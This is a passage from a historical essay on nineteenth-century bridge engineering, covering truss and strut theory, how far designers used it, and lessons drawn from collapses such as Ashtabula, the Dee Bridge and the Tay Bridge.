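In a simpler case, a stiff, level beam hangs from three identical rods, one at each end and one in the middle, with a 30-ton weight at its centre. The forces would balance if each rod carried 10 tons, but also if the outer two carried 15 each and the middle one nothing. To find the actual loads, the engineer also has to consider how far the rods stretch. The beam stays level, so all three stretch equally, and because they are identical, each carries 10 tons. If the middle rod had twice the cross-sectional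 area, it would carry 15 tons and the others 7.5 each. The forces therefore depend on the sizes of the parts, so the designer has to guess the sizes before calculating the forces needed to choose them.

Navier had a general method in the 1820s for frames with too many bars to solve by balancing forces alone, but engineers overlooked it. Maxwell published one in 1864. Charlton reports that it remained unknown in continental Europe for many years, and the German engineer Otto Mohr found it independently in 1874. In Italy, Luigi Menabrea proposed in 1858 that the true forces are those that store the least energy in the stretched bars. For example, if three identical rods share a load of 30, the stored energy rises with the square of the force in each rod. Forces of 10, 10 and 10 give 300 units and forces of 15, 0 and 15 give 450, so the equal split stores less energy. Alberto Castigliano challenged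 Menabrea's proof and supplied a better one in the 1870s.

Engineers built before they had an exact answer. Thomas Bouch, who later designed the Tay bridge, used an approximate theory for the Belah viaduct of 1860, which Charlton counts as a success. American builders largely avoided the difficulty by using simple trusses held together by pins. The drawback was that a truss with no spare bars can collapse if one bar breaks.

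### Why struts needed tests

A part in tension is easy to size once the engineer knows the force. At the old British limit of 5 tons per square inch, a bottom chord carrying 80 tons needs 16 square inches of wrought iron, however long the bar is. Length does matter for a part in compression, because the part can buckle.

The Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler worked out the load at which a slender column buckles in 1744, a century before railways needed it. For a column whose ends can turn freely, the load is

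P = π²EI/L²

where E is the stiffness of the material, L is the length, and I measures how much of the cross-section lies far from its centre. Ends held so firmly that they can't turn make the load four times greater.

Euler's buckling formula includes a column's stiffness but not its strength. Halving the length quadruples the predicted buckling load, so for a short enough column the formula gives a load higher than the one that crushes the metal. The formula also assumes that the column is perfectly straight and loaded exactly through its centre. A real column is slightly bent from the start, so it begins to bow sideways under small loads, and the metal on the inner side of the bend can reach its limit well before the column reaches Euler's load.

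Engineers had doubted the formula for decades because their tests didn't agree with it. Yura (2018), in *Column design*, points out that the early tests did not reproduce the end conditions Euler assumed. In 1840 the English experimenter Eaton Hodgkinson published results for more than 250 columns of cast iron, wrought iron and wood. He had hoped to confirm Euler, but found that strength fell with the length to the power of 1.7, not 2. Lewis Gordon, an engineering professor at Glasgow, then used the results to fit a formula of his own, which his colleague Rankine published in 1858. Hasluck, in *Calculating Strength Of Struts*, gives it as

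p = f / (1 + a(l/h)²)

where p is the breaking stress, f the crushing strength of a short block, l the length and h the smallest thickness. The constant a came from Hodgkinson's tests and was 1/3000 for wrought iron with fixed ends. Yura prints this constant with another measure of width, the radius of gyration, but it fits the tests only when h is the thickness.

*Solid Columns* derives the measured values below, for square wrought-iron bars with flat ends, from Hodgkinson's experiments. The Euler values assume fixed ends and a typical stiffness of 12,500 tons per square inch. The Gordon values use Hasluck's crushing strength of 16 tons.

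| Length ÷ thickness | Measured (tons per sq. in.) | Euler | Gordon–Rankine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 21.7 | 731 | 15.7 |
| 15 | 15.4 | 183 | 14.9 |
| 30 | 11.3 | 46 | 12.3 |
| 60 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 7.3 |
| 90 | 4.3 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| 120 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 180 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Euler's formula is useless for the stocky bars and fairly good for the slender ones. Gordon's formula is close almost everywhere, but this isn't an independent test because he fitted its constant to the same experiments.

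Gordon's formula has some basis in theory. In 1822 Thomas Tredgold, a self-taught English engineer, had added the stress from direct compression to the stress from bending in a column whose load sits slightly off centre. Gordon kept the form of Tredgold's result but replaced the off-centre distance, which a designer could only guess, with a fitted constant. The formula gives the crushing strength for a very short column and 48,000/(l/h)² for a very long one, where Euler's gives about 41,000/(l/h)². In 1889, three decades after Gordon's formula, John Perry showed that the constant could be calculated from the strength and stiffness of the metal. For these bars his reasoning gives about 1/2,570, which is fairly close to the fitted value.

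An exact formula for an off-centre load was published in the same year as Rankine's book. Engineers rarely used it because the load appeared on both sides of the equation, so they had to solve it by trial and error. American engineers later moved even further from theory by drawing straight lines through their test results. Soo-Hoo (1911), in *Economic Development of Bridge Construction*, calls the straight-line formula the most popular one in America.

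Hasluck recommends a factor of safety of 6 for short pillars and 10 for long ones, which suggests that engineers had little trust in any formula for slender columns. Even with a factor of 6, the end post in the example would have to be a solid bar 7 inches square, or 49 square inches of iron. A bar carrying the same force in tension at 5 tons per square inch would need only 14 square inches.

Builders therefore made struts hollow, or riveted them from plates and angles with open latticework between, to get more stiffness from less metal. But Hodgkinson's tests on solid bars could not show how a latticed strut would fail. In 1907 the cantilever bridge at Quebec, whose consulting engineer was Theodore Cooper, collapsed during construction after its latticed lower chords began to bow. According to Yura, investigators blamed shear (the tendency of the two sides of such a strut to slide past each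 other), high working stresses, and an underestimate of the bridge's own weight.

Yura also blames competing column formulas and a lack of common rules for much of the failure rate in the 1870s, which he puts at one American bridge every two weeks. He seems to overstate their role, because most of the formulas were versions of Rankine's, and Clarke and Vose emphasized derailments and bad floors far more.

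### What the calculations left out

Whipple's method finds the worst place for a train to stand, but doesn't give the extra effect of its speed. Robert Willis and George Stokes had studied moving loads in Britain in the late 1840s, but only in simple cases, and most designers made a rough allowance for speed. Balancing forces also doesn't account for the damage from repeated loading that Baker and Wöhler described. The truss calculation can turn the sideways pressure of wind into a force in every bar, just as it does for the load of a train, but it needs the pressure as an input, and engineers had little idea how hard a gale pushed on a large bridge.

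The calculation also assumes that each bar can turn freely at its ends. Bars with riveted joints can't, so they bend a little when the truss sags, which adds to the stress from the direct push or pull. Engineers learned to calculate this extra stress only towards the end of the century. Charlton says it was small if the bars were slender. American pin joints came closer to the assumption, although a rusty or tight pin may not turn much either.

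The result of the worked example would be the same if one of the bars had a crack in it. The calculation gives the force that a bar must carry, but the designer has to trust that the iron is as good as the sample in the testing machine. The calculation also treats each joint as a point, although a real joint is a pin through a hole or a group of rivets, with the force concentrated around the edges. Whipple left the extra metal for connections out of his comparisons. This was reasonable for choosing between types of truss, but designers still had to design the joints, mostly from tests and experience.

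### Explanations and fitted formulas

The truss calculation explains why each bar carries the force it does, so it works for a span of 60 feet or 500 and for timber as well as steel. It needed no new science. Soo-Hoo wrote that simple bridges required only the principle of the lever and the rule for combining forces, both of which he thought the ancients had known. In the nineteenth century, people like Whipple began applying these principles to every bar of a bridge and published the method.

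Designers mostly calculated how much force the metal could bear with formulas fitted to tests, such as Gordon's for struts and the Launhardt–Weyrauch formula for repeated loads. *The strength of cast iron columns* (Swailes and Aja Fernandez De Retana) reports that engineers still usually assess old cast-iron columns with a form of the Gordon–Rankine formula. That use is fairly safe because the columns are of the kind that Hodgkinson tested. Using a fitted formula for a new shape or size is riskier, as the latticed struts at Quebec showed.

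To build a safe bridge, a designer had to be right about both the force in each part and the strength of the iron. In the example, the force of 80 tons in the bottom chord comes from theory, and the limit of 5 tons per square inch comes from tests and custom. If the designer calculates only half the true force, the chord will be half as strong as it should be. The same happens if the calculation is right but the iron has half the expected strength.

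## Whether designers used the theory

A published method like Whipple's makes a bridge safer only if someone uses it to size the bars. Schools may not teach the method, and an engineer who learns it may work in an office that copies its earlier designs. But a draughtsman who picks a beam from a printed table of safe loads is relying on theory, even if he couldn't have calculated the table himself.

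### British offices

The fullest evidence on what designers did comes from Britain. In *The Design of Structural Ironwork 1850–1890*, Stanley Smith (1992) examined the papers engineers presented to their institutions, the books they could buy and their training. He concludes that designers probably still commonly used rules of thumb in the 1880s and 1890s, and that wide use of structural theory was very unlikely.

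At the Institution of Civil Engineers, a typical paper of the late 1840s described a finished structure and left out the theory. One described the iron roof of Lime Street station in Liverpool, which two eminent engineers, William Fairbairn and Joseph Locke, had checked for safety, apparently relying on experience rather than calculation. Papers from the 1850s onwards contained more theory, but purely descriptive ones continued into the 1880s. The Institution's 7,500 members were probably the better-informed part of the profession. Fourteen smaller societies, with a combined membership of about 3,500 in 1888, published even more practical papers. One speaker in Liverpool began a talk on wrought-iron girders by declining to discuss how to calculate the forces in them.

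Rankine tried to put everything a civil engineer needed into one volume, his *Manual of Civil Engineering* (1862), but reviewers often complained that such textbooks were too theoretical. Other authors sold large engraved plates of existing bridges for designers to copy. Molesworth promised readers of his popular pocket-book that they would need little more than "a mere knowledge of arithmetic". Ewing Matheson, who defended English bridges against American criticism in 1874, had written a manufacturer's handbook with almost no mathematics.

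Most young engineers learned the work as paying pupils in an office. In 1870 the Institution reported that theoretical knowledge was not "absolutely necessary", because practical experience would make up for it. Fleeming Jenkin, the professor of engineering at Edinburgh, disagreed in an appendix, writing that most pupils knew no algebra and could not apply a simple formula from a pocket-book. The alternative was a formal course, and the United Kingdom had only ten. As late as 1893 the new civic universities produced only 93 graduates, and Smith could not tell how many of them were engineers.

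Smith's argument is convincing for the ordinary office, but it may understate how far theory had reached. He relies on what engineers said and read, not on their calculation sheets, and he covers roofs and buildings as well as bridges. He treats graphic statics as a craft technique because it depended on skill in drawing. But a draughtsman who drew a correct force diagram was using theory, even if he could not explain it. The same is true of an engineer who used the safe-load tables that a steel firm published in 1892. The firm assumed that very few engineers could justify the size of a beam themselves.

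Designers of the largest bridges also used calculations. Gustave Eiffel complained in 1888 that English engineers had "almost bypassed calculations" and relied on trial and error and small models. That can't be true of the Forth Bridge, then under construction, because its stress limits depended on the calculated forces.

### The Continent and America

French and German engineers had better schooling than British ones, according to Smith. Their courses were longer and covered more, and a qualification led to government posts and a higher social position. Jenkin and other British reformers expected engineers trained this way to be better at solving new problems from first principles. This evidence is indirect. Much of it comes from people who wanted better schools in Britain, and it describes what students learned, not how French and German offices sized their bridges.

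If Matheson was roughly right about how rarely Britain's iron railway bridges fell, British builders achieved a good safety record with little theory, which counts against the view that theory made bridges safe. They may have done it by copying bridges that had lasted and using plenty of iron.

In America a few people knew the theory well, but many builders did not know it at all. Charles Macdonald, who wrote a paper on the Ashtabula collapse for the American Society of Civil Engineers, named five men, including Whipple, who had built iron bridges in the West by 1865, and thought such names "could almost be counted upon the fingers". By 1877 he believed that any well-known bridge engineer would have seen that the Ashtabula bridge was unsafe.

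Some of this knowledge came from Europe. John Roebling, for example, had studied engineering in Berlin, according to The Bent of Tau Beta Pi's *Success & Failure* (2007). By the 1870s, American schools taught bridge design too. Wiggin's *The Ashtabula Bridge* (1877) was a civil engineering thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where other students of the period wrote about a lattice girder and an iron railway bridge. A few theses can't show how many graduates later designed bridges, or whether their employers let them use calculations in their work.

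The big bridge companies employed engineers, but Vose pointed out that anybody could open a bridge shop without knowing the business. One company guaranteed that a bridge in the main street of a New England town would carry a ton per foot. The joints could safely hold 20,000 pounds but would have had to hold 60,000 under that load. Experts put the factor of safety at 1.15, but the company's president wrote to the newspapers that the bridge was "perfectly safe". According to Vose, the company had built hundreds of highway bridges.

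### Rider's truss, 1850

Nathaniel Rider patented his truss of cast and wrought iron in November 1845. It was well received, according to Griggs's account in Structure magazine. Three prominent engineers who judged it at a New York fair in 1846 recommended it for spans that were not too long, and it won a gold medal. The New York & Harlem Railroad bought several, and one of the railroad's engineers recommended them from experience. The American Railroad Journal assured readers that the design followed scientific principles and that even a vigilant observer could see no bending as trains went over.

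In November 1847 the same journal printed Whipple's calculation that some of the wrought iron carried 26,000 pounds per square inch, which was far too much. Rider's admirers had been looking at standing bridges, and overstressed iron shows little outward sign. At that stress, a 66-foot bar stretches by only about three quarters of an inch.

The New York & Erie Railroad's Rider bridge, near Lackawaxen in Pennsylvania, had a span of 66 feet and was about two years old when a livestock train crossed it in July 1850. The engine driver heard a crack, sped up and got the engine to solid ground, but the tender and the cars fell.

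The railroad's president, Benjamin Loder, said the bridge had not been an experiment, because several other railroads had used the type satisfactorily. Loder and his directors then decided to use no more iron bridges. The two small ones left on the line were Whipple's and had given no trouble, but the railroad planned to replace them with wooden ones. If Vose was right that wooden bridges fell far more often than iron ones, the decision probably made the railroad less safe.

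Whipple replied that parts of Rider's bridges had less than half the iron they needed. Roebling supported him and said that most builders put up bridges at random or by "rule of thumb". But Roebling thought the weakest points were at the ends, next to the abutments. The collapse is good evidence that the bridge had too small a safety margin, but it does not confirm Whipple's figure for any particular bar.

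Griggs thinks Rider probably did not know Whipple's method, which was not published until after the patent. The railroad has less of an excuse, because the leading railroad journal published the criticism at about the time the bridge was built.

### Ashtabula, 1876

The Ashtabula bridge was expensive. Amasa Stone, the president of the railroad, spent $75,000 to replace a wooden bridge with a single iron span of 157 feet. Stone had bought the rights to the Howe truss from his brother-in-law and had built many in wood.

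In a Howe truss the diagonals are in compression and the uprights are in tension, the reverse of the Pratt truss. This works well in timber, because a thick timber diagonal does not buckle easily. It works less well in iron, because it puts the compression into the longer bars, which buckle more easily. Suppose a panel is as deep as it is long and has to pass on a weight W. In a Pratt truss, an upright of length v carries W in compression, while in a Howe truss a diagonal of length 1.414v carries 1.414W. Euler's buckling load is inversely proportional to the square of the length, so the Howe diagonal needs about 2.8 times the bending stiffness of the Pratt upright (1.414 × 1.414²).

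Stone made the problem worse by building each main diagonal and the top chord from several I-beams set side by side, without riveting them together. Whipple later thought this was probably the main fault. By Euler's formula, five separate square bars can hold only a fifth as much as one square bar with the same total amount of iron.

Joseph Tomlinson, who drew the plans, warned Stone that the diagonals were too weak, and Stone dismissed him, according to Griggs's article on Ashtabula in Structure magazine. The work then passed to Albert Congdon, the railroad's master machinist. Peet's *The Ashtabula Disaster* (1877) prints an abridged version of Congdon's testimony, in which he admits that he "never calculated" the strength of the members and did not think himself a competent bridge man. When the foreman, A. L. Rogers, knocked out the blocks under the new bridge, it sank six inches. Stone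 had the diagonals rearranged, and the scaffolding stayed in place until November 1866.

The Ashtabula bridge fell under a passenger train on the night of 29 December 1876. Three engineers who investigated for the Ohio legislature found that the parts in tension were very strong and the parts in compression very weak. Vose gives the lowest factors of safety in their findings as 1.6 and 1.2, for a train standing still. If the train was half the total load, adding 25 per cent to its weight to allow for speed would reduce 1.2 to about 1.07. A span that long would probably need a smaller addition, but the margin was already very small.

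The engineers also worked out a simple remedy. An I-beam is about five times as hard to bend in the direction of its web as it is sideways. Diagonal plates riveted across each group of beams would have stopped them from bending sideways, making the main diagonals five times as strong. In the top chord, the plates would also have shortened the length free to buckle, making it ten times as strong. Even a factor of safety of 1.2 would have risen to 6. The engineers added that Stone could then have left out much of the iron.

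An engineer in 1865 could have calculated that the diagonals were far too weak, though not how many years they would last. Whipple's method would have given the force in each diagonal, and Rankine had published Gordon's formula for the strength of struts seven years earlier. The strength of slender struts was still uncertain, and Macdonald thought the collapse showed that engineers needed better tests of them, but the uncertainty was too small for anyone to mistake a safety factor of 1.2 for one of 6. In 1853 Whipple had built an iron railroad bridge of nearly the same span, 147 feet, and it was still carrying trains when Stone's fell.

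There are other explanations for the collapse. Stone blamed a derailed locomotive. Macdonald's reconstruction makes this less likely, because the top chord gave way almost directly under the train just as the first engine reached the far abutment, and that engine got to solid ground, though a derailment further back is possible. The Bridge Owners' Forum says a very heavy train overloaded the bridge, but the legislature's committee found that the load was ordinary.

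A flawed casting is harder to dismiss as a cause of the Ashtabula bridge's collapse. The bridge's diagonals and top chord met at cast-iron blocks, and Macdonald found that a lug on one block had broken across an air hole that took up half of the lug's cross-section. Gasparini and Fields (1993) conclude in *Collapse of Ashtabula Bridge on December 29, 1876* that the bridge very likely fell because of fatigue and brittle fracture at a flaw in a casting. They report that only one of the original investigators noticed the flaw, while most of the others checked only whether the bridge was strong enough for a steady load.

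No truss calculation would have found the air hole in the casting. If the casting broke first, Stone might have strengthened the diagonals and still lost the bridge. However, the coroner's jury complained that each part depended on nearly all the others staying in place, and beams riveted into one piece might have held when the lug broke. A calculation would probably still have prevented the disaster, because few designers who saw those factors of safety would have gone on to build that bridge, but this is less certain than the committee made it sound.

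### Groveland, 1881

The highway bridge at Groveland had six spans of about 125 feet. The builder charged $28,000 for the ironwork, about $37 a foot. For that price the county was supposed to get a bridge that could safely carry 3,000 pounds per foot besides its own weight. Vose calculated that the promised load would stress the iron to 50,000 pounds per square inch, though it could safely bear only 15,000. The theory needed for this calculation was more than thirty years old. He also describes an unnamed bridge, almost certainly the same one, that "five minutes of honest arithmetic" would have condemned on the day it was finished.

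Vose was right that the calculations showed the bridge was unsafe, but they do not explain why the span fell when it did. By his account, the team and the snow weighed no more than a tenth of the promised load, so they can have added only about 5,000 pounds per square inch to the stress in the iron. When new, the bridge had held at least twice that load in a test. Unless its own weight had already brought it close to breaking, the iron must have been bad or damaged, or a joint must have been weaker than the bars. Vose warned that a bridge could pass every calculation and still break under the first train if its parts were badly connected.

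Better theory would not have helped the county, since nobody made the builder show that the bridge could carry the promised load. An expert's objection did not always stop a bridge from being built, either. Vose tells of another New England bridge that county commissioners built because it was cheap, even though a well-known engineer had rejected the design as unsafe. Because the bridge had not yet fallen, they cited it as proof that they had been right.

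### Slow spread or small effect

All three bridges fell after Whipple had published his method, so the lack of a truss theory can't explain their collapse. The theory could still have made bridges safer, because a competent person who applied it would have rejected each of these designs. In the first two cases, someone had objected years before the collapse. If only a handful of American designers could calculate a truss in 1865 and most good firms could by 1890, the theory would have lowered the failure rate decades after its publication.

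Griggs offers some support for this, writing that the Rider collapse started a slow process in which railroads hired trained engineers to design their bridges instead of buying whatever a bridge company offered. But better iron, written specifications and closer inspection spread over much the same years, so they could explain a late fall in the failure rate equally well.

Three notorious failures can't settle the matter, because they are known partly for their bad design and provide no evidence about properly calculated bridges that fell anyway. A truss at Fish's Eddy in New York may be one of these. It collapsed twice in fifteen years, the second time in 1897 under a slow-moving, empty coal train. In *Structural Evaluation of the Ontario & Western Railway's Original Iron Truss Bridge*, Golliher, Monaco and Mazurek (2022) note that nobody established the cause, but that the hangers holding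 up the floor beams were of an unusual and vulnerable design. Because the load was so light, a faulty detail is a more likely cause than undersized main bars.

Better evidence would come from recalculating a large number of old bridges and checking whether the ones with low factors of safety fell more often. Some of the records exist. After three truss failures in the state, the New York Board of Railroad Commissioners issued a report in June 1891 on the forces in its railroad bridges. It ran to 1,880 pages, according to the Allegany County Historical Society's *Bridges on Lackawanna & South-Western Railroad*, which lists the particulars of nine of them. One bridge over the Genesee River had two spans of 120 feet with trusses 21 feet deep, a dead load of 1,100 pounds per foot and a train load of 2,866. Leaving out the extra weight of the engine, the force in the chords at mid-span comes to

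(1,100 + 2,866) × 120² / (8 × 21 × 2) ≈ 170,000 pounds

for each of the two trusses. With the sizes of the bars and the quality of the material, a researcher could work out the factor of safety, and then look for what became of the bridge.

The sample would have to be very large, because collapses were rare. If 0.7 per cent of truss spans designed without calculating the forces fell in a decade, and 0.35 per cent of those designed with calculations, a study that followed both groups for ten years would need about 6,700 spans in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It would be more practical to start with the bridges that fell, match each one with several standing bridges of the same type, age and traffic, and find out which of the designers had calculated the forces.

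If theory spread slowly and saved lives, collapses caused by undersized bars should have become rarer first at the firms that began calculating, even before they bought better iron. If theory made little difference, those firms should have done no better than careful builders who copied proven designs. Firms that hired trained engineers probably also bought better iron and wrote stricter contracts, so the most useful cases for separating the effects would be firms that made one of these changes several years before the others.

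## What collapses taught

Many designers ignored the theory they could have read, so they may have learned more from collapses than from books. But a collapse makes other bridges safer only if somebody notices it, investigates it and finds the cause, an engineer devises a remedy, and the owners of other bridges adopt it. In Britain and America, these steps sometimes took no more than a couple of years and sometimes half a century.

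### The Dee Bridge, 1847

In the 1840s a plain cast-iron girder was a cheap way to carry a railway over a short gap, but founders could not reliably cast long ones. For longer spans, engineers bolted several castings end to end and added wrought-iron rods to take the tension. Pole says that George Bidder and Robert Stephenson built the first of these trussed girders, which spanned 60 feet, in about 1839. Stephenson later used the type to cross the Dee at Chester, after doubts about the riverbed made him give up a plan for five brick arches. The Dee girders spanned 98 feet, nearly 10 feet more than any earlier trussed girder (Velez 2013, *Design Complacency*).

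The rods ran level with the bottom of the girder in the middle of the span and sloped up towards the ends, where bolts held them about four feet above the girder's top. Workmen tightened the rods with screws until they pressed up against the iron, like the chain of a suspension bridge.

There were some warnings. One casting cracked before the bridge opened, and Stephenson replaced it, blaming a fault in the foundry. Painters working underneath measured the girders sinking three to five inches as trains passed, but apparently nobody told Stephenson. On the other hand, three linked trains weighing about 90 tons had crossed safely at the opening, and a government inspector had approved the bridge.

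On 24 May 1847 workmen spread five inches of broken stone over the timber floor to stop cinders from setting it alight. Pole puts the weight at 18 tons, probably for one span rather than the whole bridge, since a layer ten feet wide would weigh about that much on one span. The next train had reached the middle of the last span when the outer girder broke into three pieces. The engine got across, but the carriages fell 36 feet and five people died.

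Stephenson told the coroner's jury that the tender had probably come off the rails and struck the girder, and the eminent engineers Joseph Locke and Charles Vignoles supported him. The engineer of the company whose train had fallen thought the girder was too weak and that the stone had made matters worse. The government's two investigators, James Walker and Captain Simmons, rejected the derailment explanation. They found that the bridge would have been strong enough if the rods and castings had shared the load, but that neither was strong enough alone. Engineers have since added other explanations.

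| Explanation | Proposed by | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A derailed tender struck the girder | Stephenson, at the inquest | Keep the wheels on the track |
| The rods and castings did not share the load | Walker and Simmons, 1847 | Make the girder strong enough without rods |
| The rods pulled inwards and crushed the top of the girder | Pole, 1864 | Add iron along the top |
| The floor rested on one side of the bottom flange and twisted the girder | Later engineers, as Velez reports | Load the girder centrally |
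| Repeated trains spread a crack from a sharp corner in an ornamental moulding | Gagg and Lewis, 2004 | Round the corner, and avoid cast iron in tension |

The derailment is the least likely of these explanations. The driver felt the bridge sinking and opened the throttle, so the girder was probably giving way before anything could have hit it. The other four are harder to choose between. Pole thought the shape of the fractures showed that the top of the girder had been crushed, but a witness on another bridge said he saw a crack open from the bottom. Gagg and Lewis loaded a plastic model of the girder on one side and found that the stress concentrated at the moulding, so a crack could have started there, but the test doesn't show that one did.

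The immediate remedy did not depend on the answer. Hansard's *HC Deb 24 June 1847* records that within a month the government had asked every railway company to list its cast-iron bridges, prop up any doubtful ones and run trains over them slowly. Under an evenly spread load, a prop in the middle of a girder cuts the greatest bending moment to a quarter, which helps whether the rods are slack, the top is weak or the iron has begun to crack. The National Railway Museum notes that a similar bridge at York still has the pockets for its emergency props. Stephenson also filled in the tops of other trussed girders with cast iron, and Pole says they gave no further trouble.

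After the Dee bridge collapsed in 1847, engineers soon stopped using trussed girders in new bridges. The collapse was only part of the reason. Experiments for the Britannia Bridge over the Menai Strait, begun in 1845, were already showing that wrought-iron girders could span much further, so engineers could change quickly to a better girder.

### Bending iron until it broke

The jury returned a verdict of accidental death, but added that the girder was too weak for "quick trains" and asked for a wider inquiry. A Royal Commission began work in August 1847 and reported in 1849. Its members included Eaton Hodgkinson, who had tested columns, and Robert Willis, a Cambridge professor. Stephenson and Brunel both warned it against binding rules for engineers. It proposed none on the form of bridges, but recommended a factor of safety of six.

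Two army engineers, Henry James and Douglas Galton, tested whether a load that iron could bear once would break it after many repetitions. They used a steam engine to turn cams that pushed a bar down and let it spring back. One cam shook the bar as it pushed, and another pressed the bar down and released it suddenly, four to seven times a minute. *Experiments to Determine the Effect of Impact* (Fairbairn, 1864) gives the results for cast iron.

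| Cam | Bending, as a share of what a steady breaking load would cause | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shaking | One third | Three bars survived 10,000 bendings |
| Shaking | One half | One bar broke after 28,602; another survived 30,000 |
| Sudden release | One third | Three survived 10,000 and one survived 100,000; one broke after 51,538 |
| Sudden release | One half | Three bars broke, after 490, 617 and 900 |

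These numbers are close to those for the Dee Bridge. Six trains had crossed safely on the day it fell. At that rate, about 1,200 would have crossed in the 200 days since it opened, or 600 on each line if the traffic was even. Velez reports an estimate that the castings alone had a factor of safety of about 1.5, so without help from the rods they would have been loaded to two thirds of their breaking strength. The match is partly coincidence, since the rods must have helped a little and the bridge, unlike the bars, was never fully unloaded. But repeated loading could well have contributed to the collapse.

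The bar that survived 30,000 bendings seemed as strong as new when James and Galton loaded it steadily afterwards, although its companion had broken after 28,602. An engineer who tested the strength of a well-used girder might therefore find nothing wrong with it shortly before it failed.

Wrought iron held up better than cast iron under repeated bending. James and Galton bent one bar 100,000 times, to a little over half the strain that would have permanently damaged it, and this left a permanent bend of only 0.015 inch. Harsher tests left larger bends but did not break the bars. A wrought-iron girder was therefore more likely to sag visibly before it failed, while cast iron could break without warning.

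The tests were still too short to show what a lifetime of traffic would do to a bridge. At twenty trains a day, 10,000 bendings equal less than a year and a half of traffic, and the bar that broke after 51,538 would have lasted about seven years. Fairbairn later repeated the work on a full-size riveted beam.

### From a broken bridge to an equation

The Commission also wanted to know whether a fast train strained a bridge more than a slow one. Its experimenters ran a loaded carriage over a pair of bars nine feet long. Some bars bent two or three times as far as they did when the carriage stood still, and some broke.

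Willis simplified the problem by treating the bridge as weightless and the carriage as a single heavy point. Let L be the span, V the speed of the carriage, g the acceleration due to gravity and S the distance the bridge sags when the carriage stands in the middle. When the carriage has travelled a distance x and sunk a distance y, its motion follows

V² × d²y/dx² = g − gL⁴y / (16S × x²(L − x)²)

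The left side is the carriage's downward acceleration. On the right, gravity pulls the carriage down and the springy bridge pushes it back up. The bridge is stiffer near its ends, so a given amount of sinking produces a bigger push there.

Willis took the equation to his Cambridge colleague George Stokes, who found that it had no simple general solution. Stokes (1849), in *Discussion of a Differential Equation Relating to the Breaking of Railway Bridges*, solved it with long series worked out by hand. The shape of the answer depends on a single number,

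β = gL² / (16V²S)

which is large for a long, stiff bridge and a slow train. When β is 3, the greatest tendency to break is 1.59 times what it would be with the same load at rest. It falls to 1.33 when β is 5, 1.11 when β is 12 and 1.06 when β is 20.

For large values of β, the increase is close to 1/β. The increase occurs because the carriage runs down into a shallow dip and up again, and the bridge has to push harder to turn it upwards, as a road does when a cart runs through a hollow.

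The experimenters had made their bars as flimsy as they could, to make the effect easy to see. Stokes gives the example of a 50-foot bridge that sags one inch under an engine, for which β is about 11 at 50 miles an hour and the speed adds about 12 per cent. For the Dee Bridge, with a 98-foot span, a sag of four inches and a train at 30 miles an hour, the same theory gives an increase of less than 4 per cent. A train running smoothly at that speed would have strained the girder hardly more than a standing one, although the jury had blamed fast trains.

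Turneaure later measured fast trains bending short girders 40 to 50 per cent further than standing trains did, an increase far above what Stokes's theory gives for the 50-foot bridge. The theory leaves out rough track and the hammering of a locomotive's unbalanced wheels, which probably account for most of the gap. It also leaves out the weight of the bridge. Stokes admitted that this made the solution break down as the carriage neared the far end, and reasoned that a heavy bridge should be safer than a light one of the same strength.

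Stokes also worked out how to test the problem on a model without the full theory. To copy a 50-foot bridge of 100 tons and an engine of 20 tons, an experimenter could use a five-foot bridge weighing 100 ounces and a carriage weighing 20 ounces. The model should sag a tenth as far as the real bridge under the standing load. Its carriage should run at the real speed divided by the square root of ten, so 30 miles an hour becomes about nine and a half. Multiplying the model's deflections by ten then gives the deflections of the real bridge.

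Here, a failure clearly led to new theory. *Railway*, a reference-work article that drew on the Commission's report, turned the results into a rule that designers should reduce the permitted load in proportion to the extra bending. But the new theory mainly showed that speed was less dangerous than people had feared. The tests on repeated loading, which had no accompanying theory, revealed a greater danger.

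### Derailments and bridge floors

Many American wrecks needed much less investigation. On 17 March 1857 a local train on the Great Western railroad of Canada approached a bridge sixty feet above the Des Jardines Canal. The engine was moving very slowly when it left the rails. It cut through the timbers of the floor and dropped onto the ice, pulling the train after it, and sixty of the ninety people on board died.

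The chapter *The Protection of Bridges*, also headed *Bridge Guards*, found no trustworthy record of an investigation. The cause hardly mattered, because whatever derailed the engine, a floor that could hold it would have kept it out of the canal. The chapter recommends cross-ties and flooring strong enough to carry a derailed train up to three feet outside the rails, with a strong guard rail down the middle of the track.

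An engineer can check the arrangement by measuring it. The rails are about 4 feet 8 inches apart, so a derailed wheel can move sideways only 2 feet 4 inches before the inside of another wheel's flange meets the guard. The outer wheels then run 2 feet 4 inches beyond their rail, and the floor extends three feet beyond it, which leaves eight inches to spare. Vose's long, close-set ties and side guard timbers would have done the same job. A builder still had to make the ties large enough to carry an engine, but any competent carpenter could have found a safe size by trial.

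The remedy was cheap and easy to understand, but many railroads ignored it. Another derailment wrecked a bridge at Athol, Massachusetts, in 1870, and Vose was still complaining about bad floors thirty years after the Canadian disaster. *The Protection of Bridges* blames the superintendents' constant pressure to save money. It adds that a long spell without an accident breeds "a species of recklessness" even in cautious people. It favors a law requiring safe floors but concedes that such laws had rarely worked.

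If Vose was right that defective floors caused at least half of the worst railroad bridge disasters, the floor remedy could have saved more lives than any improvement in truss theory. It is probably the best example of safety learned from wrecks alone. But even an undisputed lesson can do little good for decades if it is adopted slowly, as this one was.

### The Tay Bridge, 1879

The first Tay Bridge carried a single track for nearly two miles across the firth at Dundee. Its designer, Thomas Bouch, raised the middle spans on tall iron piers so that ships could still reach Perth. On 28 December 1879, eighteen months after the bridge opened, all these high spans fell in a gale with a train inside them. About 75 people died.

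Bouch argued that the wind had derailed the train, which then pulled down the girders. Pinsdorf (1997), in *Engineering Dreams Into Disaster*, rejects this because the carriages were light and searchers found them still inside the fallen girders. The court of inquiry blamed the bracing between the pier columns and its fastenings, which were too weak for the gale. Its president also thought the bridge badly built and maintained.

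More recently, researchers enlarged photographs of the wreckage and found many broken lugs, the projections on the columns that held the ends of the bracing bars. The engineer Henry Petroski wrote in American Scientist (2004) that this strongly suggests the piers were loose and swayed too much under passing trains, until repeated loading broke the lugs. The gale would then have pushed over piers that traffic had already damaged. The photographs show failures in the same parts that the inquiry identified, so the dispute is mainly about how much of the damage the wind did that night.

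Wind was the part of the story that engineers quantified. The Astronomer Royal, George Airy, had advised Bouch to expect a wind pressure of about 10 pounds per square foot on his planned bridge over the Forth. In 1881 a government committee recommended that designers of railway bridges allow for 56. For 1,000 square feet of exposed ironwork, this change raises the sideways force to allow for from about 4.5 tons to 25.

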